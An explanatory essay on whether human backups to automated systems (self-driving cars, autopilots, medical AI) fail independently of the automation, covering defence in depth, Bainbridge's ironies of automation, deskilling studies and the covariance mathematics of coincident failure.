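# When automation hands control to a person: can a human backup be independent?

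## What is a human backup, and what would make it independent?

A human backup is a person whose job is to act when an automated system fails or reaches its limits. Examples include the driver of a car that steers itself, the pilots of an airliner on autopilot, and a doctor who reads the scans that an AI model could not classify with enough confidence. In each case, engineers have automated the ordinary work and left the exceptions to a person. Control passes to that person in a handover, which may come with or without warning.

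Human backups matter to safety because they can catch the automation's errors. If the person catches most of them, accidents should be rarer than with the automation alone. How much rarer depends on whether the person tends to fail on the same occasions as the automation.

### Barriers and defence in depth

A barrier is one of several safeguards, any of which should be enough to stop an accident. Defence in depth is protection by several barriers in series, so that harm requires all of them to fail. Nuclear engineers have worked the idea out in detail. In the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels of protection for a reactor. Conservative design keeps the plant running normally, and control systems detect and correct departures from normal running. Behind them stand engineered safety systems, then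 procedures for managing a severe accident, and finally an emergency response outside the plant. Each level comes into play if the one before it fails. (Reactor engineers keep the word "barrier" for physical structures that hold in radioactive material. The wider sense suits cars and software better.)

The group treated human mistakes the same way as equipment failures. It wanted to prevent either kind of failure at one level from jeopardising the levels behind it, and it called the independence of the levels "a key element" in meeting that aim. The group's successors returned to this point in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), which concerns small modular reactors. They wrote that experience since 1996 had shown that plants needed to strengthen defence in depth, partly through adequate independence between levels. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear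 Safety*, a textbook, treats complete independence as an objective that designers should pursue as far as is technically feasible but cannot meet in every conceivable accident.

### Taking over on request, and catching a silent failure

People often use the term "human backup" for two different jobs. The first is to take over when the automation issues a takeover request, a signal to assume control. The second is to notice and step in when the automation fails without warning, which is called a silent failure.

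A backup who only has to answer requests to take over can read or talk in the meantime, but must then switch quickly to a task already under way. A backup who has to catch silent failures must watch the whole time and decide, without any prompt, that a machine which is nearly always right has gone wrong. A louder alarm helps only with requests, since silent failures don't trigger it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) identified monitoring and taking over as the two kinds of task that automation leaves to an operator. Bainbridge added that a control system can "camouflage" a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control.

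The level of automation determines which jobs the driver holds. The usual scale is *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International. It grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere that a person could drive). The levels that matter for human backups are 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises continually and does the rest of the driving, so it is the driver's job to catch silent failures. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), drivers must permanently monitor both the road and the system, because the system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions. The system cannot warn the driver about conditions it does not recognise. The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is still engaged, based on hands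 on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. UNECE concedes that this monitoring detects only physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, such as motorway traffic jams, and the person becomes what SAE International calls a fallback-ready user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines this user as someone who is qualified and able to drive, and who is receptive both to the system's requests to take over and to evident failures in the vehicle. In SAE's example, a traffic-jam system meets a crash scene it cannot handle and issues a request, and the user takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage. The system should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

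SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the latest revision, summarises Level 3 as automated driving with human driving needed "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". A sudden loss of tyre pressure is evident because a person in the driver's seat will feel it whatever else they are doing, but a stopped lorry that the sensors have missed is not evident to somebody reading a message. The user therefore has to take over on request, and nobody has the job of watching for errors in the system's perception. The person can still override the system on seeing something wrong, although the design does not depend on this.

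At Level 4 the automation has to provide its own fallback. If it fails or leaves the conditions it can handle, and nobody takes over, it must be able to bring the car to a low-risk stop by itself, which driving rules call a "minimal risk condition". SAE International describes a driverless car in a city centre that has a system failure, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. A Level 3 car may be able to do the same in some places, such as those with a clear shoulder, but its makers do not guarantee it everywhere. People may still have a role at Level 4. *Automated Driving Roles*, a comparison of the terms that different regulatory frameworks use, lists a human assistant who can advise the system, perhaps by interpreting a police officer's hand signals, without driving or performing the fallback.

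International rules are starting to cover these higher levels. A UN forum approved the first global regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation was not yet final, and under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months.

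Airline pilots do both jobs. When an autopilot disconnects, an alarm sounds and the crew must fly the aircraft by hand. While the autopilot is engaged, the crew monitor it, because it can follow a wrong instruction or respond to a bad sensor reading without setting off an alarm. An aircraft also has no hard shoulder to stop on. Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that cannot be shut down, so somebody or something has to stabilise it.

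An AI model that refers cases to people usually creates only the first of the two jobs. For example, a model that sorts chest scans into normal and abnormal might compute a confidence score for each scan and send those that score below a threshold to a radiologist. Passing a case to a person instead of deciding it is called deferral. The radiologist answers these requests, generally with minutes to respond where a driver has seconds. But the radiologist never sees a scan that the model classifies wrongly with high confidence. Unless the hospital also pays somebody to check a sample of the cases the model decided, it has no human backup against the model's silent failures.

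### The product rule and its condition

Suppose that a car's automation fails once in every 1,000 demands, where a demand is any occasion on which safety depends on it. Suppose also that the driver fails once in every 10 attempts to take over, by reacting too late, by doing the wrong thing or by not reacting at all. The product rule multiplies these figures:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

By this calculation, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. The calculation is attractive because even a driver who gets one takeover in ten wrong makes the car ten times safer, but it holds only if the failures are independent.

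Two events are statistically independent when the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Write A for "the automation fails" and H for "the person fails". The following is true in all cases, independent or not:

P(A and H) = P(A) × P(H | A)

The last term, P(H | A), is the conditional failure rate, which is how often the person fails when the automation has failed or given up. Independence means that P(H | A) equals P(H), the person's failure rate over all occasions. An analyst may use the general figure of 1 in 10 for the conditional rate only if this holds.

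If the automation fails 1,000 times in a million demands and the driver fails on 100 of those occasions, the joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000, as the product rule predicts. If the driver instead fails on 500 of them, the rate is 1 in 2,000. The coincident-failure ratio is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence would predict, so here it is 5. The ratio cannot exceed 10 in this example, because at 10 the driver fails every time the automation does and adds no protection. It can also fall below 1. If the driver failed on only 20 of the 1,000 occasions, joint failures would occur once in 50,000 demands, a fifth of the rate the product rule predicts.

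The driver's overall failure rate barely distinguishes these cases. Suppose researchers could stage a takeover at every one of the million demands, and the driver failed at 10 per cent of the 999,000 where the automation was working properly. If the driver also failed at 500 of the 1,000 where the automation failed, the overall rate would be 10.04 per cent. If the failures were independent, it would be exactly 10 per cent. No realistic trial would detect that difference, although the first car has five times as many joint failures as the second. To measure the conditional failure rate, researchers have to look at the occasions when the automation actually failed, which are rare.

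### Why separation is not independence

A driver and a computer do not necessarily fail independently, even though they are very different barriers. They share no wiring or code, and a software crash does not disable the driver.

Separation protects against some causes of joint failure. The IAEA group recommended physically separating redundant lines of safety equipment so that a fire in one zone would not destroy them all. But separation cannot stop a cause that reaches both barriers from outside. The same group warned that fires, floods and earthquakes could cause an accident and also impair the means of coping with it. Nuclear engineers call this a common cause failure. In their guidance on small modular reactors, the IAEA advisers noted that several reactors on one site might be more prone to it, since one external hazard can strike them all and they may share a control room.

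Barriers may also all depend on the same later step. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, describes this for the physical protection of nuclear sites. Each successive layer detects or delays an intruder, but all of them depend on guards responding. If the guards do not come, a second fence only delays the intruder longer.

The same reasoning applies to people. Two pilots in separate seats still fly through the same storm. A hospital can send the scans its model is uncertain about to a radiologist at another company, but the radiologist and the model still work from the same blurred image. Such separation may be useful for other reasons, such as reducing the pressure on a reviewer to agree with the model's developers. But independence depends on how often failures coincide, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

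The cause of dependence most relevant to human backups is shared difficulty, which means that some situations are hard for both the automation and the person. The gap between the joint failure rate and the product of their separate failure rates depends on the covariance between difficulty for the automation and difficulty for the person.

### A car in thickening fog

Suppose a driver on a motorway is reading a message on the car's screen with a Level 3 system engaged, and fog begins to form. The UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, ties the car's maximum speed to what its sensors can manage in the conditions, so the car slows down. The fog thickens until the system can no longer continue. The regulation counts "inclement weather" among the unplanned events that call for a takeover request, which the system must issue as soon as it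 detects the problem. When the system issues the request, the message disappears from the screen.

The system keeps driving while it waits. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, it begins a manoeuvre to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It may begin immediately only if there is a severe failure. At a steady 100 km/h, the car would travel about 280 metres in those ten seconds.

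This fallback is for a driver who does nothing. If the driver responds, that switches off the system, including the automatic stop. A person who was reading a few seconds earlier is then largely responsible for avoiding the vehicles ahead.

Suppose this driver fails in one of every 10 takeovers, counting all kinds. When fog is the reason for the request, the failure rate could be higher, because the fog that shortened the range of the sensors has also shortened the driver's view, and there is little time to work out where the other cars are. It could also be lower, because fog usually builds up visibly over minutes, and a driver who noticed the car slowing may have put the message aside and taken hold of the wheel before the request came.

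## Why do automation and people find the same situations hard?

The car in the fog handed over control because its sensors no longer reached far enough ahead. Automation also hands over control for other reasons, some of which have nothing to do with how hard the situation is for a person. The reason for a handover is therefore evidence about whether the person is likely to fail too.

### What makes automation give up

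Many handovers happen because the system has left its design limits, the conditions in which its engineers intended it to work. For a car, these might include the type of road, the speed and the weather. Leaving these limits is not always dangerous. A system built for motorways hands over at the exit, where on a clear day the driver only has to handle an ordinary slip road. Heavy snow also takes the car outside its limits, but it leaves the driver with a much harder task.

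Another common reason for automation to hand over control is disagreement between sensors. An airliner carries several airspeed sensors, and its computers compare their readings. If one of three readings is far from the other two, the computers can ignore it and use the others. If all three differ, the computers cannot determine which is right, and the autopilot disconnects. Because this method detects only disagreement, it misses the error when all three sensors are wrong by the same amount.

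An AI model that sorts images may hand one to a person because its confidence is low. Sometimes the image is ambiguous, like a faint shadow on a chest scan that could be a tumour or a blood vessel, and a radiologist may also be unsure. At other times the image is clear but unlike those in the model's training data. A scan of a patient with an unusual implant might get a low confidence score even though a radiologist would recognise the implant at once. The score alone does not distinguish these cases.

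A system can also reach the limit of its control authority, the amount of steering, braking or other control available to it. Suppose ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft. The autopilot keeps the wings level by applying more and more control in the opposite direction. This camouflages the problem, as Bainbridge described, because the crew feel nothing unusual. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the aircraft starts to roll.

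### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 Bainbridge argued that people tend to be badly placed to take over when automation hands them control, for several reasons, starting with how the system is designed. Her argument was mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and was based on existing studies.

Designers often regard operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", because nobody chose them to suit a person and designers may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

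Taking over requires skill at the controls. Bainbridge cited studies in which plant operators moved a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made the process swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. Being out of practice also makes faults harder to diagnose, because when a correction does not work, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy.

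The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting and observing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills on manual ones, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Even an operator with good general knowledge needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

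These weaknesses matter most when the operator has to take over from the automation. By then, something is probably wrong with the process, and the operator may have to do something unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs to be more skilled than average and to have a lighter workload, although automation has eroded the skill and the emergency has added to the workload.

An operator who only monitors is no better off. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge claimed that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also cannot check a fast computer's decisions one by one, and can only judge whether the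 results look acceptable. That requires knowing how the system should behave. The first crews of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did not know about MCAS, software that could push the nose down.

The most successful automation seldom needs anyone to intervene, so it may need the greatest investment in training. Barry Strauch, a retired member of the US National Transportation Safety Board's staff, returned to this argument in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) and concluded that the problems it raised were still unsolved. Strauch also cited an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, who found that operators detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring automation.

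Bainbridge's reasoning makes it likely that a person will perform worse after a long period of automation than after manual control. It does not establish how much worse, and most of it applies to any takeover, whatever caused it. Whether the automation and the person both fail also depends on the situation that led to the handover.

### Five routes to joint failure

The simplest reason is that some scenes are hard for both, such as a foggy motorway or a bowel that is not clean during a colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, sometimes with AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Residue can hide a growth from the camera, and then neither the endoscopist nor the AI has an image of it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports how often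 endoscopists working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They found one in 9 of 48 patients whose bowels were poorly cleaned (19 per cent) and in 362 of 1,395 whose bowels were well cleaned (26 per cent). With so few patients in the first group, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

Other situations would be manageable if the person and the machine were not relying on the same faulty information. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in such a situation in a Boeing 747 simulator. They simulated a blockage in the tubes and ports used to measure airspeed, which made every airspeed display in the cockpit wrong in the same way. Fifteen pilots checked other instruments, as pilots should, but no instrument showed the correct airspeed.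 Fifteen also followed the false reading until the control column shook, a warning that the wings were about to stop producing enough lift. Half of the pilots set off this warning at least four times.

The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter but left the others in the cockpit working, so this time the pilot could detect the fault by looking across at them. Five pilots made no visible check, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did check also strayed, which suggests that a second source of information helps only if the pilot believes it soon enough. An autopilot uses the same airspeed sensors as the crew's displays. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that faulty airspeed readings preceded the handover on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

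The person's skills may also have weakened through long monitoring and lack of practice. Airliners now have a flight management computer, which stores the planned route and guides the aircraft along it. Before such computers, pilots navigated by working out their position from a series of radio beacons. None of the 16 pilots in the simulator still practised this, even occasionally. If the computer fails, a pilot has to navigate by a method they last used years ago.

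Automation sometimes hands over control too late, or when the system is already in a bad state. The crew of the aircraft with ice on one wing would take over while the plane was rolling, with the controls far from their normal positions and no explanation. They might be startled, and would have to work out the cause while correcting the roll. Cook, Simpson and colleagues, engineers at the defence company BAE Systems, noted in *Three laws good* (2018) that automation has masked failures that operators noticed only when they switched it off. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds and without warning. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought, they should not build the process.

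The last reason is that automation removes the easy cases and leaves the person only the hard ones. Cook and colleagues called this "residualisation" and traced it partly to cost. Their example is software that steers a vessel by moving several control surfaces, such as rudders and fins. Engineers can test the software with every surface working, and perhaps with one broken. But six surfaces that may each be working or broken give 64 combinations, and testing them all is expensive. The cheapest solution is to hand over to the crew when more than one surface fails. The crew then steer the vessel only when it is damaged.

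Cook and colleagues illustrated the effect with an example in which 90 per cent of operations are simple and have a 1 per cent chance of failure, while the other 10 per cent are complex and have a 10 per cent chance. Failures in simple operations then make up 0.9 per cent of all operations and failures in complex ones make up 1 per cent, for a total of 1.9 per cent. If automation takes over the simple operations and never fails at them, the total falls to 1 per cent, so automating nine-tenths of the work removes slightly less than half of the failures.

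The crew members are as skilled as before, but their own failure rate has risen from 1.9 to 10 per cent because they no longer do the operations at which they nearly always succeeded. An analyst who took their failure rate from the old records would underestimate it by a factor of about five. If lack of practice then raised their failure rate in complex operations from 10 to 19 per cent, the automation would have prevented no failures overall.

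Hard scenes and faulty instruments can occur without automation. People drove in fog before it existed, and a blocked airspeed sensor also misleads a pilot flying by hand. Automation creates the other three routes, because without it people would not have to monitor a machine for long periods, take over from it or lose the easy work to it. Automation can also create more hard scenes. Cook and colleagues pointed out that designers use the speed of computers to operate vehicles in conditions that people could not handle. If the automation fails there, even an alert and well-practised crew may be unable to recover.

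This distinction affects what an analyst can learn from old records. Fog crashes from before automation give some indication of how drivers cope with fog, but not of how they cope with it five seconds after looking up from a message. That evidence can only come from people who have used the automation for some time.

### How much do practice and attention decline?

Casner and colleagues wanted to know which flying skills pilots keep after years of using automation. Their 16 volunteers, all working airline pilots, had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, with about three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each pilot flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (climbing away after abandoning a landing) with different amounts of automation. A copilot working for the researchers followed instructions but offered no advice.

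The pilots had largely kept their skill at the controls. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. (The flight director is a display that shows which control movements to make.) Yet when they flew without either, they did not make significantly more errors on arrivals and approaches than they did with more automation. On arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 when the automation did everything. In the missed approach, partial automation was harder than none. When steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, pilots made speed errors on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32 with both off.

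The pilots were much worse at keeping track of the flight. When Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune in to a radio beacon, and 15 flew to it. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots remembered how to operate the equipment, but often did not keep checking where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

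About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with full automation and 7 per cent without autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed displays failed (0.76).

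This pattern fits Bainbridge's argument, but the experiment could not show that automation caused it. Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without automation, and no record of how well these 16 pilots had navigated in the past. Naturally inattentive pilots might both daydream more and fly worse, with or without automation. Forgetting is still a plausible explanation, because in a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues built on, pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their skill at the controls but became significantly worse at recalling and following procedures.

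Vasta and Biondi (2025) noted in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when partial automation was on, while others did not.

The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues does have data from before and after AI was introduced. It used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting growths in late 2021 and then switched it on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked in both periods. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it. The 95 per cent confidence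 interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Lost skill is one explanation. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The results with AI switched on give some support to these alternatives. With AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before they had it. If only their unaided skill had changed, it would have had to fall by more than the AI could make up. A change in patients or workload would lower detection rates both with and without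 AI, even if the endoscopists had lost no skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers recorded how often an endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the rate before AI. The trial could have missed a moderate effect. The confidence interval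 for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may come from a temporary habit of relying on AI, which disappears once people stop using it. If so, the Polish comparison is more relevant to a human backup, who still works with the automation and has to manage without it when it fails.

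Some endoscopists may even learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but lost skill is not an inevitable result of working with a machine. Direct clinical evidence of lost skill is also thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it directly, the Polish one.

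### Does better automation make its failures worse?

If practice and attention decline as automation does more, people should recover worst from the failures of the most capable systems. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. It would be a problem for the product rule, because improving the automation would also raise the person's conditional failure rate. A rate measured with an older system would then be too low for its replacement.

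Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments to look for this trade-off, and found it. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when a system takes on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or does more of the work within a stage. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work to do as long as the system functioned properly, but they performed worse when it failed. They also tended to have a poorer grasp of what was happening.

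Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the result applied to complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. The predicted trade-off did not appear. In an exchange with David Kaber, another automation researcher, they also argued more generally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers cannot simply deduce from experimental data how people will perform in them.

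Wickens and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, did not accept this as a refutation. In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation), they agreed that the simulator study had found no effect, but denied that it had tested the trade-off properly. The trade-off can appear only if the automation helps enough for people to come to depend on it and that same automation then fails.

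Nuclear operators train regularly in simulators, work in teams and follow detailed procedures, any of which might protect them from the effect. Most drivers have none of these. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to expect that people with little training for failures will recover less well when more capable automation fails. For trained professionals the question remains open, because a single study that finds no difference cannot rule out a modest one.

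### Situations that are hard only for the machine

There are strong reasons to doubt that the person and the machine will fail together. Suppose the traffic lights at a junction are stuck on red and a police officer is waving cars through. An automated car has to detect the officer, tell them apart from other pedestrians, work out which car the wave is meant for, and follow it despite the red light. Its training data may contain few examples, and officers wave in different ways, so the car may well stop and ask for help. A person in the driver's seat understands the situation at a glance. Most drivers have known since childhood what a police officer's raised palm means, and if they are unsure, they can look at the officer's face or creep forward to see how the officer reacts.

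In many other handovers, the machine reaches a limit set by its sensors, its training data or the law, and the person does not share that limit. Mud can cover a car's camera while the driver has a clear view through the windscreen. Roadworks can leave two sets of lane markings, which confuse the software although a driver can follow the cones. A car may hand over at a border because its maker has no permission to operate on the other side.

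Even residualisation supports the objection to some extent. The vessel's software hands over control when two control surfaces have failed, partly because nobody paid to test that combination. Some untested combinations of failures may still leave the vessel easy to steer. A machine's design limits partly reflect what its makers could afford to verify, and the cost of verifying a situation is a poor measure of how difficult it is for a person.

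People also solve problems that nobody anticipated. Cook and colleagues cited Apollo 13, where the crew and the engineers on the ground turned the lunar module into a lifeboat after the spacecraft was crippled. Bainbridge agreed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. If most handovers involved problems like these, the person would fail less often after a handover than in general. The coincident-failure ratio would then be below 1, and the product rule would overestimate how often the automation and the person both fail.

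A scene that is easy for a person to understand can still make for a difficult takeover, however. A driver who has been reading for half an hour has to look up, find the officer and work out why the car needs help. This is usually manageable because a car waiting at a junction can keep waiting, but it would be harder if the car handed over at speed. It is worse still if the car fails without alerting the driver. If it mistakes the officer for an ordinary pedestrian and drives on, the driver's ability to read hand signals helps only if the driver happens to be watching. The objection therefore deals with scenes that are hard for both the car and the driver, but not with the difficulties that automation itself creates.

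It isn't always obvious which situations are hard only for the machine. Pedersen and colleagues noted that abnormal tissue may look different in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and that the images used to train their AI system may not have included such tissue. An endoscopist who specialises in the disease might spot it easily, while one who rarely sees it might miss it as often as the AI does. Researchers therefore have to measure shared difficulty for each combination of machine, group of people and type of situation.

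The driver's failure rate in takeovers also changes as the machine improves. Suppose a car issues 1,000 takeover requests. In 800 of them the situation is hard only for the machine, and the driver fails 2 per cent of the time. The other 200 are hard for both, and the driver fails 40 per cent of the time. The driver therefore fails in 16 plus 80 takeovers, or 9.6 per cent. The makers then collect more training data on hand signals and roadworks, which eliminates 700 of the requests that were hard only for the machine. Of the 300 that remain, the driver fails in 2 plus 80, or 27 per cent. Failures fall from 96 to 82, so the car is somewhat safer, but an analyst who still used the old rate of 9.6 per cent would expect only 29.

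## How much does shared difficulty change a reliability estimate?

In the last example, the driver's failure rate rose only because the easy takeovers had disappeared. A failure rate therefore depends on which situations go into the average. The product rule uses the person's average failure rate over all situations, even though the automation hands over in only some of them.

### From one situation to the average

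Let x be a situation, such as driving on a motorway at 100 km/h with 60 metres of visibility and a lorry ahead. Let a(x) be the probability that the automation fails or hands over control in that situation, and h(x) the probability that the person fails if they have to take over. Even when x describes the situation closely, neither outcome is certain, because sensor readings and a person's attention vary.

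We assume for now that the two failures are independent within each situation. This means a driver in this particular fog is just as likely to fail after a real handover as after one staged by a researcher. The chance that both fail in situation x is then a(x) × h(x).

The overall rate is the average of that product across all situations, with common situations counting for more than rare ones. Using E for an average of this kind:

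P(both fail) = E[a × h]

The product rule takes the two averages first and then multiplies them, which gives E[a] × E[h]. The difference between the two results is the covariance of a and h:

P(both fail) = E[a] × E[h] + Cov(a, h)

To calculate the covariance, an analyst subtracts the average of a(x) from its value in each situation, does the same for h(x), multiplies the two differences, and averages the results. If the automation and the person tend to do badly in the same situations, the covariance is positive and the product rule underestimates joint failure. If the covariance is zero, the rule is correct, and if it is negative, the rule overestimates joint failure.

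### A driver who is good on average

Suppose that 99 per cent of the situations a car meets are ordinary and 1 per cent are hard, perhaps because of thick fog. The automation gives up in 0.01 per cent of the ordinary situations and 10 per cent of the hard ones. The person fails in 1 per cent of ordinary takeovers and 50 per cent of hard ones. These figures are invented, but they make the effect easy to follow over a million situations:

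| | Situations | Automation gives up | Person then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 99 | 1 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,099 | 501 |

The automation hands over control in about 0.11 per cent of situations. If the person had to take over in every situation, they would fail in 1.49 per cent of them. Multiplying these rates, as the product rule does, gives a joint failure rate of about 16 in a million. The true rate is 501 in a million, so the coincident-failure ratio is about 31.

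Hard situations make up 1 per cent of the driving but 91 per cent of the handovers. The driver therefore fails in about 46 per cent of handovers, compared with 1.5 per cent averaged over all driving. An analyst who used the 1.5 per cent figure would conclude that the driver prevents harm in more than 98 per cent of the automation's failures, but the true figure is just over half.

Now suppose that engineers improve the automation so that it never hands over control in ordinary situations. Handovers fall by 9 per cent, from 1,099 to 1,000, but joint failures fall only from 501 to 500. The person's failure rate in handovers rises from 46 to 50 per cent, so a company that tracked this rate might conclude that its drivers were getting worse. If the engineers instead halved the handover rate in fog, joint failures would fall to 251.

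Training can also lower the overall failure rate while preventing few joint failures. A course that halved the driver's failures in ordinary takeovers would cut the overall rate by a third, to about 1 per cent, but would prevent only roughly one joint failure in every two million situations.

### Why the covariance is seldom zero

The mathematics comes from research on software. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If the programs failed independently, a few mediocre ones could form a highly reliable system.

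In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee showed why this was unlikely. They defined each input's intensity as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs by different teams are like two random draws from the same population, so a(x) and h(x) are the same function. The covariance of a function with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

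Their illustration uses two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60 per cent chance. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of the 25 per cent expected from independent tosses. Neither coin affects the other, but the first coin's result is a clue to the condition, which affects the second coin's chance of landing tails.

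The error from assuming independence comes from variation in difficulty, so it remains even when the average failure rate is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, the programs failed on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. If their failures were independent, five programs would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but with varying difficulty it took 17. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a more extreme example. Every program handles 99 per cent of the inputs correctly, and the failures are concentrated in the remaining 1 per cent. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.37 per cent, which is 110 times the rate given by the product rule.

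A driver and a car are not two draws from one population, and fog may affect them to different degrees. The covariance still cannot be negative if neither a nor h falls as a single underlying difficulty, such as the density of the fog, increases. If two situations are picked at random, the automation and the person are each at least as likely to fail in the foggier one. The product of the differences in a and h is therefore never negative, and its average over all pairs is twice the covariance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this result, a form of Chebyshev's inequality, to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. The covariance is zero only in special cases, such as when the checker is equally likely to fail in every situation.

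Knight and Leveson reported an early test of the theory in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In a million tests, six programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry. One such mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

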